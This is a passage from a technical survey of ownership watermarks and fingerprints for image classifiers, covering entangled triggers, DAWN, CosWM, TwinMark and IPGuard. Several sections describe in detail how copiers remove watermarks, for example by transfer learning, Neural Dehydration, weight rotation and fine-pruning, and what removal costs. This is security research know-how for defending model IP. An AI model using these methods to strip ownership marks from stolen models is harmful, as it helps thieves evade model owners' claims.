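| Input | Source's score | Source's answer | Copy's score | Copy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | yes | 0.42 | yes |
| (0.3, 0.4) | −0.30 | no | −0.28 | no |
| (0.8, −1) | 0.80 | yes | −0.23 | no |

The distilled copy answers ordinary inputs correctly but has lost the watermark. To prevent this, owners can make the source model process trigger images the way it processes ordinary ones, so that a student model learns both together, or put the watermark in the source model's ordinary answers. Watermarks in generated text also rely on ordinary answers, and can mark language models trained on that text.

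### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues watermarked a small digit classifier by training it to give a wrong label to images with an added white square. The marked images and the ordinary digits activated largely different neurons, so a copier who sent only ordinary digits learned little about the neurons that held the watermark. To fix this, they proposed entangled watermarks, which train the same neurons to handle both kinds of image.

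Suppose the triggers are truck photographs with a small square, labelled "cat". During training, the owner regularly mixes them with photographs of real cats and measures how well each layer keeps the two groups apart, using the soft nearest neighbour loss:

SNNL = −(1/N) Σ_i ln( Σ_j e^(−d_ij²/T) / Σ_k e^(−d_ik²/T) ).

Here d is the distance between the activations of two images, j runs over the other images in the same group as image i, and k runs over all other images. The temperature T sets how quickly distant images stop counting. The loss is near zero when each group forms its own cluster and rises as the groups mix. For a layer with a single neuron and T = 1:

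| | Triggers | Cats | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 and 1 | 5 and 6 | 0.00 |
| Mixed | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 3.38 |

The owner wants mixing, so the training loss subtracts this quantity:

cross-entropy − κ · (sum of SNNL over the layers).

A larger κ entangles the groups more strongly but can reduce accuracy. The network recognizes triggers partly with the neurons it uses for cats, so a student that learns to recognize cats from its answers also learns some of the response to triggers.

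In the main experiments, the copier had the source model's training images, labelled them with the source model, and used the same network design. The table gives the share of triggers that the copies matched, minus the share that an unmarked model matched.

| Data | Ordinary triggers | Entangled triggers | Source accuracy lost to entangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 points |
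| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 points |
| Clothing, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 points |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 points |

Accuracy fell by 0.81 points on average. Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner could claim a copy at the 5% significance level with just under 100 queries, even with the 18.7% match rate on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 results had a standard deviation of 12.3 points between runs, so an owner would probably miss some copies. The CIFAR-10 source model matched only 25.7% of its triggers.

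### Wrong answers for a few queries

With *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, leave the source's training alone. The prediction service gives a few wrong answers, and the copier plants the watermark by training on them. For each query, the service does the following:

1. It calculates a keyed hash, a string of 256 bits that looks random but is always the same for the same query and secret key.
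2. It reads the first 128 bits as a number. If the number falls below a limit, the service will answer wrongly. The owner sets the limit so that this happens for fewer than 0.5% of queries.
3. It uses the other 128 bits to shuffle the highest probabilities, which changes the top class.
4. It stores the query and the wrong answer under the client's account.

If the owner's service returns wrong labels for 0.5% of queries, a copier who sends 50,000 photographs receives about 250 wrong labels. A large network trained on these labels memorizes them, as it would memorize Adi and colleagues' abstract images. The owner later sends the same 250 photographs to the suspected copy and checks whether it gives the same wrong labels. Because each client sends different photographs, the owner can also tell whose queries trained the copy by finding which client's set matches.

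The owner can use the binomial formula from the previous section to decide how many matches are enough. Suppose a model has 256 classes and the owner has 70 triggers, each assigned a wrong label. If an independent model gives each assigned label with probability 1/256, the chance of 14 or more matches is below 2⁻⁶⁴, so a copy that retains only a fifth of the triggers still provides strong evidence.

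Li and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 copy matched 92% of its triggers when its accuracy peaked at 79%. In a test with one of the extraction attacks from the PRADA study, a copy of a digit classifier matched all its triggers. The wrong labels also reduced that copy's accuracy from 95% to 79%.

Szyller and colleagues put customers' loss of accuracy at 0.03% to 0.5%. This average is small, but a clinic that sends 1,000 scans could get five deliberately wrong diagnoses, and resubmitting the scans would return the same errors. The method also assumes that the copier doesn't know any of the right answers. A copier who has true labels for some of the images, or can query a rival's model, can discard the answers that disagree.

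Slightly altering an image would change its hash and might reveal the correct answer. To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a coarse version of the source model's internal activations, which small alterations should not change, but they did not include this step in their experiments.

### A wave in the probabilities

A copier can also train on the average of answers from several companies' models, a method called ensemble distillation. If one service wrongly answers "truck" and three others answer "cat", the student learns "cat". *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) presents CosWM, a watermark designed to survive this averaging.

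The secret key consists of one class, a frequency f and a random direction v. For each input x, the service multiplies the pixel values by the numbers in v and adds up the products to get a single number, p. It then changes the probabilities q of the m classes:

chosen class: (q + ε(1 + cos(f·p))) / (1 + 2ε)

every other class: (q + ε(1 − cos(f·p)) / (m − 1)) / (1 + 2ε).

The new probabilities still add up to 1. If the chosen class is "cat" and ε is 0.05, the cat photograph from earlier gets these answers, depending on its value of p:

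| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without watermark | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Cosine at its highest | 0.732 | 0.236 | 0.032 |
| Cosine at its lowest | 0.641 | 0.281 | 0.077 |

The watermark can shift the probability of "cat" by 0.091 without changing the label. Averaging the model's outputs with those of three unmarked models reduces the shift to about 0.023 but doesn't change its frequency. The owner trains the source model with these altered probabilities to reduce the loss of accuracy.

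The owner tests a suspect by sending it images like those the copier used, ideally from the stored queries, and recording the probability of the chosen class for each value of p. A periodogram, which measures how strongly data rise and fall at each frequency, should show a peak at f if the suspect is a copy. Charette and colleagues reliably found the signal with 100 usable answers when the copier had queried one watermarked model, and with 1,000 when the copier had averaged eight models. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the signal is stronger in a student that fits the source's answers better. The test works only if the suspect returns probabilities.

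In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result when they ran CosWM with their own data and networks. They found the signal in nine of ten watermarked source models but in none of the 20 copies. They caution that this compares particular implementations and queries, so it doesn't settle how robust CosWM is.

### TwinMark

Some services return an embedding instead of probabilities, or offer both. A copier can train a student to match either one, but that training doesn't teach the student a watermark that is only in the other. Karim and colleagues' method, TwinMark, therefore writes the same 64 secret bits, called the payload, into both outputs.

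TwinMark's embedding watermark is in the second moment of the features, which is the average of their products with one another. TwinMark scales each image's feature vector to length 1. For each bit, the key selects several directions and gives each a plus or minus sign. The owner projects the features onto each direction, squares the projections, adds the squares with their signs, and averages the sum over a fixed set of images. A positive average is a 1 and a negative one is a 0. An extra training loss pushes every average towards the right sign.

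Here is one bit, read from two images with two features each. The first feature counts as plus and the second as minus.

| | Features of image 1 | Features of image 2 | Score of image 1 | Score of image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Copy | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.96, 0.28) | −0.28 | 0.84 | 0.28 |

The copy matches neither image well, and image 1 alone would give the wrong bit. But the errors cancel in the average, which gives the correct bit.

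The service adds a small pattern to the logits that depends on the predicted class. The pattern packs the 64-bit payload into 32 numbers, so the average logits of one class give the owner 32 equations for 64 unknowns. TwinMark flips the signs of the bits differently for each class to get more equations. With 100 classes, the owner has 3,200 equations and can solve for the payload.

Karim and colleagues trained ten source models on CIFAR-100, each with its own key, and copied each one in both ways. A bit error rate of 50% is what random guessing would give.

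| What the copy was trained to match | Wrong bits in the embedding | Copies detected from the embedding | Wrong bits in the logits | Copies detected from the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3.4% | 10 of 10 | 49.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Probabilities | 49.8% | 0 of 10 | 11.1% | 10 of 10 |

Each copy inherited only the watermark in the output it imitated. The logit watermark also has to be added during the source model's training. When Karim and colleagues added it to models that were already trained, they detected only two of ten copies.

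An independent model should get each bit right half the time. If a suspect gets 50 of 64 bits right, the p-value is

Σ C(64, i) / 2⁶⁴, for i from 50 to 64, = 0.0000035,

or about one in 280,000. TwinMark runs two tests on each output and doubles the smaller p-value to allow for that, which gives at most seven in a million. Its limit for a detection is one in a thousand, so 46 correct bits are enough. In each copy trained on the embedding, the measured differences from the source guarantee that at least 50 bits are right. Karim and colleagues couldn't give such a guarantee for any logit bits.

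Tests on ten unmarked source models and their copies produced no false positives. Ten models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Testing 100 keys on each model produced a few false positives, all from two of the keys.

The watermark lowered the source's accuracy by 1.3 points, from 62.6% to 61.4%. The copies' classifiers lost less than half a point, but the watermarked embedding became less useful. When Karim and colleagues classified images by their five nearest neighbours in the embedding, the copies trained on it lost 4.4 points.

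All the students in this study started from the same random weights as their source, which a real copier wouldn't have. Karim and colleagues also trained students of four other designs, which shared no starting weights with the source. They detected all 20 copies trained on the embedding and 19 of the 20 trained on probabilities. The embedding watermark also passed into every copy in tests on skin-lesion images, object detection and detection of satellite-navigation jamming.

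Whether the logit watermark can be detected depends on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, Karim and colleagues did not detect the watermark in the logits of any of five copies, even with a shorter payload of 32 bits.

### Removing TwinMark from a copy

Karim and colleagues ran five standard removal attacks on the copies from the CIFAR-100 study. Four of them, including fine-tuning and fine-pruning (pruning followed by fine-tuning), erased the logit watermark from all ten copies. The embedding watermark survived all five attacks in every copy, but none of the attacks retrained the part of the network that holds it.

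The attacks reduced the copies' accuracy from 58–59% to 40–47%. Unmarked copies lost just as much, because the attacks were crude. A gentler attack might remove the logit watermark with less damage.

A suspect model's operator can also evade the embedding watermark without retraining the model. The operator can rotate the embedding by multiplying every image's features by the same rotation matrix. All distances between images stay the same, so the embedding remains just as useful, but the owner's key no longer fits. Karim and colleagues rotated the embeddings of ten watermarked source models and then detected none of the watermarks. The operator can instead change the answers for only the images that the owner tests, because TwinMark doesn't keep those images secret.

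The experiments didn't cover services that return only the top class or the top few classes. A thief who takes the source model's weights also escapes the logit watermark, because the service adds it only when answering a query. The embedding watermark stays in the weights. In all ten stolen models, it survived 4-bit quantization, fine-tuning and the pruning of half the weights.

### Triggers that survive copying

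TwinMark and CosWM work only if the suspect model returns probabilities or embeddings. Owners who can see only hard labels need triggers, and four recent methods improve on entangled triggers.

*T2S*, by Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, rehearses the copying while the owner is still training the source. The owner keeps a practice copy and repeats two steps. They first train the practice copy a little on the source's answers to ordinary images, then check how badly it does on the triggers and adjust the source so that the next practice copy will do better. The adjustment uses the chain rule:

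change in trigger loss per change in source = (change in trigger loss per change in copy) × (change in copy per change in source).

The sum still includes the ordinary classification loss, weighted to protect accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the triggers were 500 truck photographs labelled "frog", each with a faint pattern added.

*DeepTracer*, presented by Yang, Chen and colleagues at a 2026 conference, builds triggers from ordinary images. Each trigger combines four shrunken images from different classes, and its label is the class to which an unmarked model gives the lowest probability. An extra loss pulls images with the same label together, so the triggers end up close to real images of their assigned class. The owner then keeps only triggers that work on both the source model and a practice copy and fail on an unmarked model. A suspect model that matches the labels of more than 20%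 of them counts as a copy.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues also developed *ComMark* (2025), which uses image compression as the trigger. The owner removes fine detail from some training images, much as JPEG does, and gives them all one secret label. People can hardly see the difference. But ordinary JPEG files go through nearly the same steps, so an honest customer's photographs might trigger the secret label. The main test of accidental triggering leaves out plain JPEG. With the related WebP format, 19% of CIFAR-10 images got the secret label, compared with about 10% for most other kinds of processing.

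The table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10 when a copier used the Knockoff Nets attack.

| | T2S | DeepTracer | ComMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, marked against unmarked | 89.5% against 90.1% | 85.6% against 85.3% | 88.1% against 89.8% |
| Copy from probabilities: accuracy | 86.9% | 75.9% | 72.3% |
| Copy from probabilities: triggers matched | 99.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Copy from the top class: accuracy | 82.0% | 67.0% | 53.8% |
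| Copy from the top class: triggers matched | 97.6% | 74.7% | 94.5% |

T2S has the most convincing result because its copies are nearly as good as the source. The test is also demanding because the copier used the source's own training images, whereas copying with unrelated images tends to preserve triggers. On CIFAR-100, copies trained on the source's top class for each image matched 68.7% of the triggers. The match rate also fell when copies learned from the true labels as well as the source's probabilities, to 73.9% on CIFAR-10 and 80.7% on CIFAR-100.

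Class-feature watermarks (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Class-feature Watermark*) assign one label to a varied set of images from outside the source model's task. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, 250 images are enough. Further training makes the activations for these images resemble those for ordinary images and keeps them close to one another, so that they stay together after copying. Watermarking lowered the source model's accuracy from 93.6% to 93.3%.

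Copies made with 25,000 queries matched 94% of the triggers under one extraction attack and 88% under another, with accuracies of 89.3% and 85.9%. After Xiao and colleagues' own removal attack, the rates were 79% and 75%. On a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, the lower rate was 64.7%. In these figures, a trigger counts as a match if the model gives it either the secret label or a second label that triggers tend to move to after removal. Unmarked CIFAR-10 models matched 12% of triggers by this measure.

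### Why the published rates don't give a ranking

Some of the highest match rates come from copies too inaccurate to be useful. On traffic signs, a ComMark copy trained on the top class matched 100% of the triggers but classified only 3.7% of ordinary images correctly, against 94% for the source. All the triggers have the same label, so a broken copy that gives this label to almost every image would score just as well. DeepTracer's CIFAR-100 copies also matched 100% of the triggers under the Knockoff Nets attack, but their accuracies were only 31% and 34%.

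The data-free attack, which uses invented images, is a weak test for a different reason. In Mei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, all T2S triggers survived it, but so did 85% of an older kind of trigger.

The measures also differ. Jia and colleagues subtract the rate for unmarked models, Xiao and colleagues count two labels, and TwinMark counts bits, where guessing gives 50%. A TwinMark copy that gets 89% of its bits right is therefore not comparable to a copy that matches 89% of its triggers.

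Even the same watermark gives very different results. Four groups tested entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10:

| Tested by | Triggers matched by the source | Triggers matched by copies |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| Mei and colleagues | 100% | 15.0% from probabilities, 0.6% from the top class |
| Yang and colleagues (DeepTracer) | 19.4% | 13.0% from probabilities, 4.7% from the top class |
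| Xiao and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.7% and 99.3%, with two attacks |

Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that starts from a few real images and alters them, and its copies matched 79.8% of the triggers when trained on probabilities. Subtracting the rate at which unmarked models match the triggers would remove little of the spread in results, because that rate was only 17.5% for Xiao and colleagues. Network design doesn't explain the spread either, since the other three groups all used ResNet-18, a standard image network. The results probably depend on how each group chose the triggers, how strongly it entangled them, and which images the copier sent.

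Ranking the methods would require testing them all on the same source models, copiers and query images, as Lukas and colleagues did for older watermarks. Until that is done, an owner using one of these methods should make some copies of the watermarked model and test the copies for the watermark before releasing the model.

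## How watermarks are removed and what removal costs

A copier who suspects a watermark wants a model that still works but fails the owner's watermark test. The copier can alter inputs before they reach the model, change the model's weights, or train a new copy on the model's answers. Lukas and colleagues sort removal attacks into these three classes in *SoK*, their comparison of eleven watermarks.

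### What each kind of removal disturbs

A watermarked source model might answer "cat" when a truck photograph carries a small white square. If an operator blurs every incoming picture, the square smears into the truck, and the model may go back to answering "truck". Mild blurring does little harm to ordinary photographs. But in Lukas and colleagues' tests, altering the inputs often lowered the match rate without removing the watermark, probably because a network that can recognize a slightly blurred truck can also recognize a slightly blurred square. Blurring also doesn't affect a message in the weights, which the owner reads without sending any pictures.

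Changing a model's weights can remove its watermark because only the owner's training kept the watermark in place. When a copier fine-tunes the model on ordinary photographs, the loss corrects drift in its answers for cats, dogs and trucks, but not in its answers to the triggers. Gentle fine-tuning often leaves the watermark intact because it puts no pressure on the trigger answers to change, whereas stronger attacks add that pressure.

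The message in Uchida and colleagues' watermark depends on the signs of sums over the averaged filters, so reversing the sign of the average would flip every bit, but it would also ruin the model. Lukas and colleagues instead moved the filters part of the way toward that reversal and then fine-tuned the model to recover its accuracy. This erased the message on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and none of the other modification attacks they tried erased it on both datasets. DeepSigns, which needs the hidden neurons in a known order, failed when they shuffled the neurons, which did not reduce the model's accuracy.

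Most watermarks don't carry over to a new model trained on the original's answers, because ordinary queries rarely trigger them. DAWN is an exception because it hides wrong labels among its answers to ordinary queries. Lukas and colleagues bypassed it by sending several slightly altered versions of each picture and averaging the answers, which reduced the effect of any single wrong answer.

### A game between owner and copier

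Inventors of watermarks had mostly tested them against a few attacks they chose themselves. Lee and colleagues checked the original studies of eleven trigger-based watermarks and found that ten of the studies covered at most three of six existing attacks. When they ran all six, every watermark failed against at least two. They then designed attacks for a copier who knows which method the owner used but not the triggers, and these broke all eleven watermarks.

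Lukas and colleagues surveyed 29 removal methods, some of them new. They embedded each watermark in a CIFAR-10 classifier and an ImageNet classifier. Without watermarks, these classifiers were 94.2% and 75.5% accurate. A copier who modified the weights had a third of the training images. A copier who trained a new network had all the images but not their true labels, an assumption that is generous to the copier. An attack counted as successful if the copy scored below the owner's threshold for detecting the watermark and lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy.

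Both sides can tune their methods, and poor tuning by either would distort the comparison. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried several settings for each watermark and each attack and treated the results as a game. The copier's payoff is the accuracy of the copy if the watermark is gone, and zero if it survives. The owner wants to keep the payoff low. Suppose each side has two settings:

| | Attack setting A | Attack setting B |
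|---|---|---|
| Watermark setting 1 | 0 | 92 |
| Watermark setting 2 | 90 | 0 |

The copier's best response yields a clean copy with 92% accuracy under setting 1 and 90% under setting 2, so the owner picks setting 2. In general, the owner picks the setting whose row has the lowest maximum. A watermark is robust only if some row is all zeros.

### How high unmarked models score

A watermark counts as removed when the copy scores no higher than an independent model might, so each method needs its own threshold. Most of the original papers gave no way to set one. Lukas and colleagues used the scores of random keys on unmarked models to set a threshold at the 5% level for every watermark on both data sets.

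| Watermark | What the owner checks | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Threshold, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled triggers | a wrong class for marked pictures of one class | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Pictures with a white square | a wrong class for marked pictures of one class | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Unrelated images | one chosen class | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Abstract images (Adi) | a random class for each image | 0.15 | 0.007 |
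| DAWN | the wrong answers given to one client | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| DeepMarks | how well the weights correlate with a signature | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Noise | one chosen class | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| DeepSigns | bits in the activations | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Frontier Stitching | the correct class for adversarial examples | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Uchida's message | bits in the weights | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Blackmarks | bits, read from which of two groups of classes the answer belongs to | 0.62 | 0.81 |

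The thresholds differ mostly because the chance of a correct guess differs. A guess at a bit is right half the time, so with 100 bits an unmarked model will reach 58 correct by luck about once in 20 tries. The chance of guessing a trigger's label depends on the number of classes, so many trigger thresholds are far lower on ImageNet, which has many classes.

Other thresholds depend on the trigger images. The entangled triggers for CIFAR-10 were deer with a small square, labelled "frog", which an unmarked model still classifies as deer. On ImageNet they were tiger sharks labelled "hammerhead", and an unmarked model can easily confuse the two species. Frontier Stitching uses adversarial examples with their correct labels, and the source model already classifies half of these correctly. Unmarked models probably get most of that half right too, which gives a score near 0.5. Training a model to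 resist adversarial examples, a common precaution, can raise an independent developer's score further.

An ownership claim would need a stricter threshold than 5%, which would make every watermark easier to remove because a smaller drop in the copy's score would put it below the threshold.

### No watermark survived everything

For every watermark tested, at least one attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each watermark lowered the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, removing the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any other lowered it by at most two.

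No single attack removed every watermark from both classifiers. The most effective was transfer learning, in which the copier takes a network pretrained on other photographs and trains it further on the source model's labels. It removed even the entangled triggers, which had survived when the copy was trained from random weights. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the entangled watermark is carried by simple features such as edges and textures, which the pretrained network already has and doesn't relearn from the source model. The noise triggers and Blackmarks survived transfer learning on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues write that it removed all eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results list DAWN as a survivor. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which mixes a little of every class into each label, removed all eleven on both data sets.

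Removing a watermark by training a new copy requires images similar to the source model's training data. On CIFAR-10, a copy that started from random weights needed about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images to come within five percentage points of the source model's accuracy, and transfer learning needed about 5,000. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000 of the 1.28 million training images. Copies trained on unrelated photographs kept most of the watermarks on CIFAR-10 and were too inaccurate on ImageNet to count as successful.

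Computing time was a smaller obstacle. On one graphics processor, training an unmarked model took about an hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Transfer learning took about 40% as long on CIFAR-10 and 23 hours on ImageNet. Modifying the weights was generally much faster, and on CIFAR-10 the quickest successful attacks on DeepSigns, Blackmarks and Adi's triggers took almost no time.

### Pruning quiet neurons and rebuilding the trigger

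Several removal attacks come from research on backdoors, where the person cleaning the model is the victim rather than the thief. Fine-pruning assumes that a hidden behaviour occupies neurons that ordinary pictures hardly activate. It switches those neurons off and fine-tunes the rest to recover the lost accuracy. Entangled triggers should resist this because they share neurons with ordinary pictures, and they did in the tests reported in *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

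Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, searches for the trigger itself. For each class, it looks for a small pattern that makes the model give that class to almost any picture. An unusually small pattern for one class suggests a backdoor. The defender can then add the pattern to ordinary pictures and retrain the model to label them correctly. This method suits watermarks that add the same square to every trigger image, but not Adi's abstract images, which have no pattern in common and many different labels.

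Lu and colleagues' own attack assumes only that the weights must store something about the triggers, since the model memorized them. For each class, it generates pictures that the model confidently assigns to that class. The pictures were blurry, but those for entangled triggers contained white patches like the real squares, and those for Adi's triggers had coloured fringes like the real ones. The attack sorts the pictures into likely triggers and likely ordinary images, then retrains the model to give the likely triggers other labels.

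The removal method was tested on ten watermarks in CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the copier given 1,000 labelled images, or 2% of the training set. A removal counted as successful if the copy kept at least 90% of its accuracy, which allows a larger drop than a limit of five percentage points. The last column below applies the five-point limit to the same results.

| Attack | Watermarks removed, 90% rule | Watermarks removed, five-point rule |
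|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Laundering, based on Neural Cleanse | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Neural Dehydration | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With 2,000 unlabelled pictures from CIFAR-100 instead, Neural Dehydration removed nine of the ten watermarks, all but Adi's triggers. Without any real pictures, it removed all five watermarks that use a single trigger label, with generated ordinary images in place of training data. This lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points.

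A trigger made by altering an ordinary picture has to lie just across a decision boundary from the original, so a 2025 attack by Xiao and colleagues disrupts the boundaries around ordinary pictures without looking for the trigger. It cut the match rate of entangled triggers by about 91 percentage points and model accuracy by 0.54 points. Eight earlier methods each failed on at least one of the watermarks and backdoors in the same test.

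A watermark reported as removed can still leave a detectable trace. After the attack by Xiao and colleagues, a source model with MEA-Defender, a watermark designed to survive extraction, still matched 7.6% of its triggers, compared with 1.0% for unmarked models. This conflicts with their statement that the attack brought every watermark below the level of unmarked models. If matches are independent, an unmarked model would match eight of 100 such triggers less than once in 100,000 tries. An owner with a threshold fitted to that watermark might therefore have a strong case.

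### Narrower triggers

A copier can rebuild a trigger without finding the exact original. A network that learns to answer "cat" to one square also answers "cat" to many similar squares, and the copier needs to find only one of them. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counters this by shrinking the set of substitutes. During training, the owner shows the model the real trigger with the secret label, and noisy versions of the trigger with the correct label. The training adjusts the amount of noise automatically. If there is too little noise, the model can't tell the real trigger from the noisy versions and forgets part of the watermark.

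To measure how narrow a trigger is, Qiu and colleagues add random noise until the model is about to stop giving the secret answer, and record the noise level as the trigger's radius. For a 6 × 6 pixel patch on CIFAR-10, the radius fell from 0.357 to 0.036. The patch has 108 numbers (three colour values per pixel), so this roughly tenfold reduction shrinks the volume of possible substitutes by a factor of around 10¹⁰⁷. Accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.8%.

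The table gives the share of triggers that still worked after three attacks that reconstruct triggers, first with ordinary training and then with SEW.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Dehydration | 2.7% → 98.7% | 15% → 91% | 30% → 99% |
| MOTH | 7.7% → 97.7% | 42% → 86% | 4% → 100% |
| FeatureRE | 8.0% → 98.3% | 4% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and fine-pruning weakened the watermark only when they also did serious damage to the model.

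Narrowness explains only part of the result. Another tested watermark, ISSBA, had almost the same noise level as SEW, 0.037, but Neural Dehydration still reduced it to 4.3%. A third, EW, had a noise level of 0.114 and kept 88.7%. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other features of a watermark also matter.

Narrow triggers are also fragile, because an operator can stop them from working by adding noise to every incoming picture. In Qiu and colleagues' test, however, the noise that cut the match rate from 100% to 15% also cut accuracy from 93% to 63%. Qiu and colleagues didn't test new copies trained on the model's answers, but these would probably lose the watermark easily, since SEW trains the model to behave normally on everything except the exact trigger.

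### A certificate for small changes

New attacks keep breaking watermarks that survived earlier ones. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, tried to end this cycle by proving that a watermark survives every change to the weights up to a certain size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof doesn't apply to the ordinary match rate. The owner takes the suspect's weights, adds random noise to them, and measures the share of triggers that the noisy model matches. After 10,000 repetitions, the owner takes the median. Bansal and colleagues call this smoothing, because a small change to the weights can alter the match rate of one model abruptly but can shift the results of many noisy versions only a little. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ε the largest change allowed, then

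median after the change ≥ the score at percentile Φ(−ε/σ) before the change,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is 0.159. If the owner sorts the 10,000 noisy scores of the source model, roughly the 1,590th from the bottom is a floor for the median of any copy within that distance. The owner actually reads a slightly lower score to allow for sampling error.

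To make the floor high, Bansal and colleagues trained the source model to recognize its triggers even with noise in its weights. These are the guaranteed medians for a CIFAR-10 classifier whose triggers are pictures with added text:

| Noise σ | Accuracy | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.2 | ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.0% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 84.2% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 24% |

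The same model trained with an ordinary watermark was 89.3% accurate, so the guarantee costs three to five points.

The certificate covers only the smoothed median, so the owner needs the suspect model's weights to use it. It doesn't apply to a test through a public interface, to a fresh copy, or to changes larger than ε. It also doesn't show that independent models would fail the test, because that depends on the choice of triggers.

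Ordinary fine-tuning soon moves a model's weights further than the watermark guarantee covers. One pass of gentle fine-tuning moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2.9, and a more aggressive pass moved them by 19.9, while the useful guarantees end near 1. Bansal and colleagues defend this limit by noting that a change of 1.8 in the worst direction reduces the model's accuracy to 8%, so guarantees beyond that size would cover useless models. But a copier doesn't choose the worst direction, so a copy can stay useful after a larger change. Reordering the hidden neurons also moves the weights far beyond the limit, although it doesn't change the smoothed median.

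In practice the smoothed test often held up well beyond the certified range. On CIFAR-10 it still matched 100% of triggers after 50 passes of fine-tuning or of training on the source's labels, but it fell to zero when the copier also penalized large weights. The ordinary black-box test gained much less from the special training. After gentle fine-tuning it matched only 9.4% of triggers, against 17.2% for the ordinary watermark.

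### When removal costs as much as honest training

Researchers often limit the time or data a copier may use. Bansal and colleagues gave each of eleven further attacks one hour, about the time needed to train their classifier from scratch, because a copier with more time would do better to train a new model. No attack removed both the black-box and the smoothed signal within the hour, though several removed one. Qiu and colleagues left out fresh copies for a similar reason, arguing that someone with that much data would probably train their own model.

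A watermark can deter theft even if it can be removed, as long as removing it costs as much as building a model of the same quality honestly, because a thief then gains nothing by stealing. An attack that expensive shows only that a suspect whose model doesn't match the owner's key may still have copied it.

The comparison has to include everything the thief would otherwise pay for. Lukas and colleagues put the price of 100 hours on their graphics processor at $43 and of the 23-hour transfer-learning attack at about $10, and conclude that computing costs hardly deter anyone. An honest developer can start from the same free pretrained network, so the thief saves money by getting labels from the source model. At the $0.04 per label that Shafran and colleagues used, the thief would save $20,000 on 500,000 ImageNet labels but only $200 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels, which is hardly worth the legal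 risk.

| ImageNet classifier | Computing | Pictures | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training from nothing | $43 | 1.28 million | $51,200 |
| Honest training from a pretrained network | $10 | 500,000 | $20,000 |
| Removal by transfer learning | $10 | 500,000 | none |

The label prices are rough estimates, since sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is harder than sorting them into ten. The accuracy of the honest model in the middle row is also a guess, because Lukas and colleagues did not train one. Any fees for querying the source model would reduce the copier's saving.

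A thief who already has the weights saves far more. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Neural Dehydration produced copies with 86% to 93% accuracy, whereas fresh copies trained with the same number of images reached only 46% to 49%. Training an original model from random weights on so few images would hardly do better, so the effort of removing the watermark does not protect the owner here.

Published estimates of the resources needed to remove a watermark are also only upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. In 2021, Lukas and colleagues found only one attack that removed the entangled watermark from an ImageNet model, training a fresh copy on hundreds of thousands of images. Two years later, Neural Dehydration removed an entangled watermark without any real images, though on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset. Both groups published their code, so later copiers don't have to repeat the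 research.

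## Fingerprints taken from the decision boundary

An owner whose model never carried a watermark, or whose watermark a copier has removed, can still test a suspect model with a fingerprint. Many fingerprints rely on the decision boundary. Two networks trained independently to tell cats from dogs agree on most photographs, but they place the boundary between the two classes slightly differently. A copy tends to keep the source model's boundary. The owner therefore looks for inputs that the source classifies differently from independent models, and checks how the suspect classifies them.

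### IPGuard

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) changes an image step by step until it lies close to the boundary between two of the source model's classes. It repeats this for many images and stores the source's label for each. If a suspect model gives the same label for most of them, *IPGuard* treats it as a probable copy. The test needs only hard labels. For an ImageNet classifier, making one such image took about 76 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for a standard attack that looks for the smallest possible change.

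The fingerprint images have to lie near the boundary but not on it. Suppose a series of images blends a photograph of a cat (position 0) into one of a dog (position 1), and each model switches from "cat" to "dog" at its own position.

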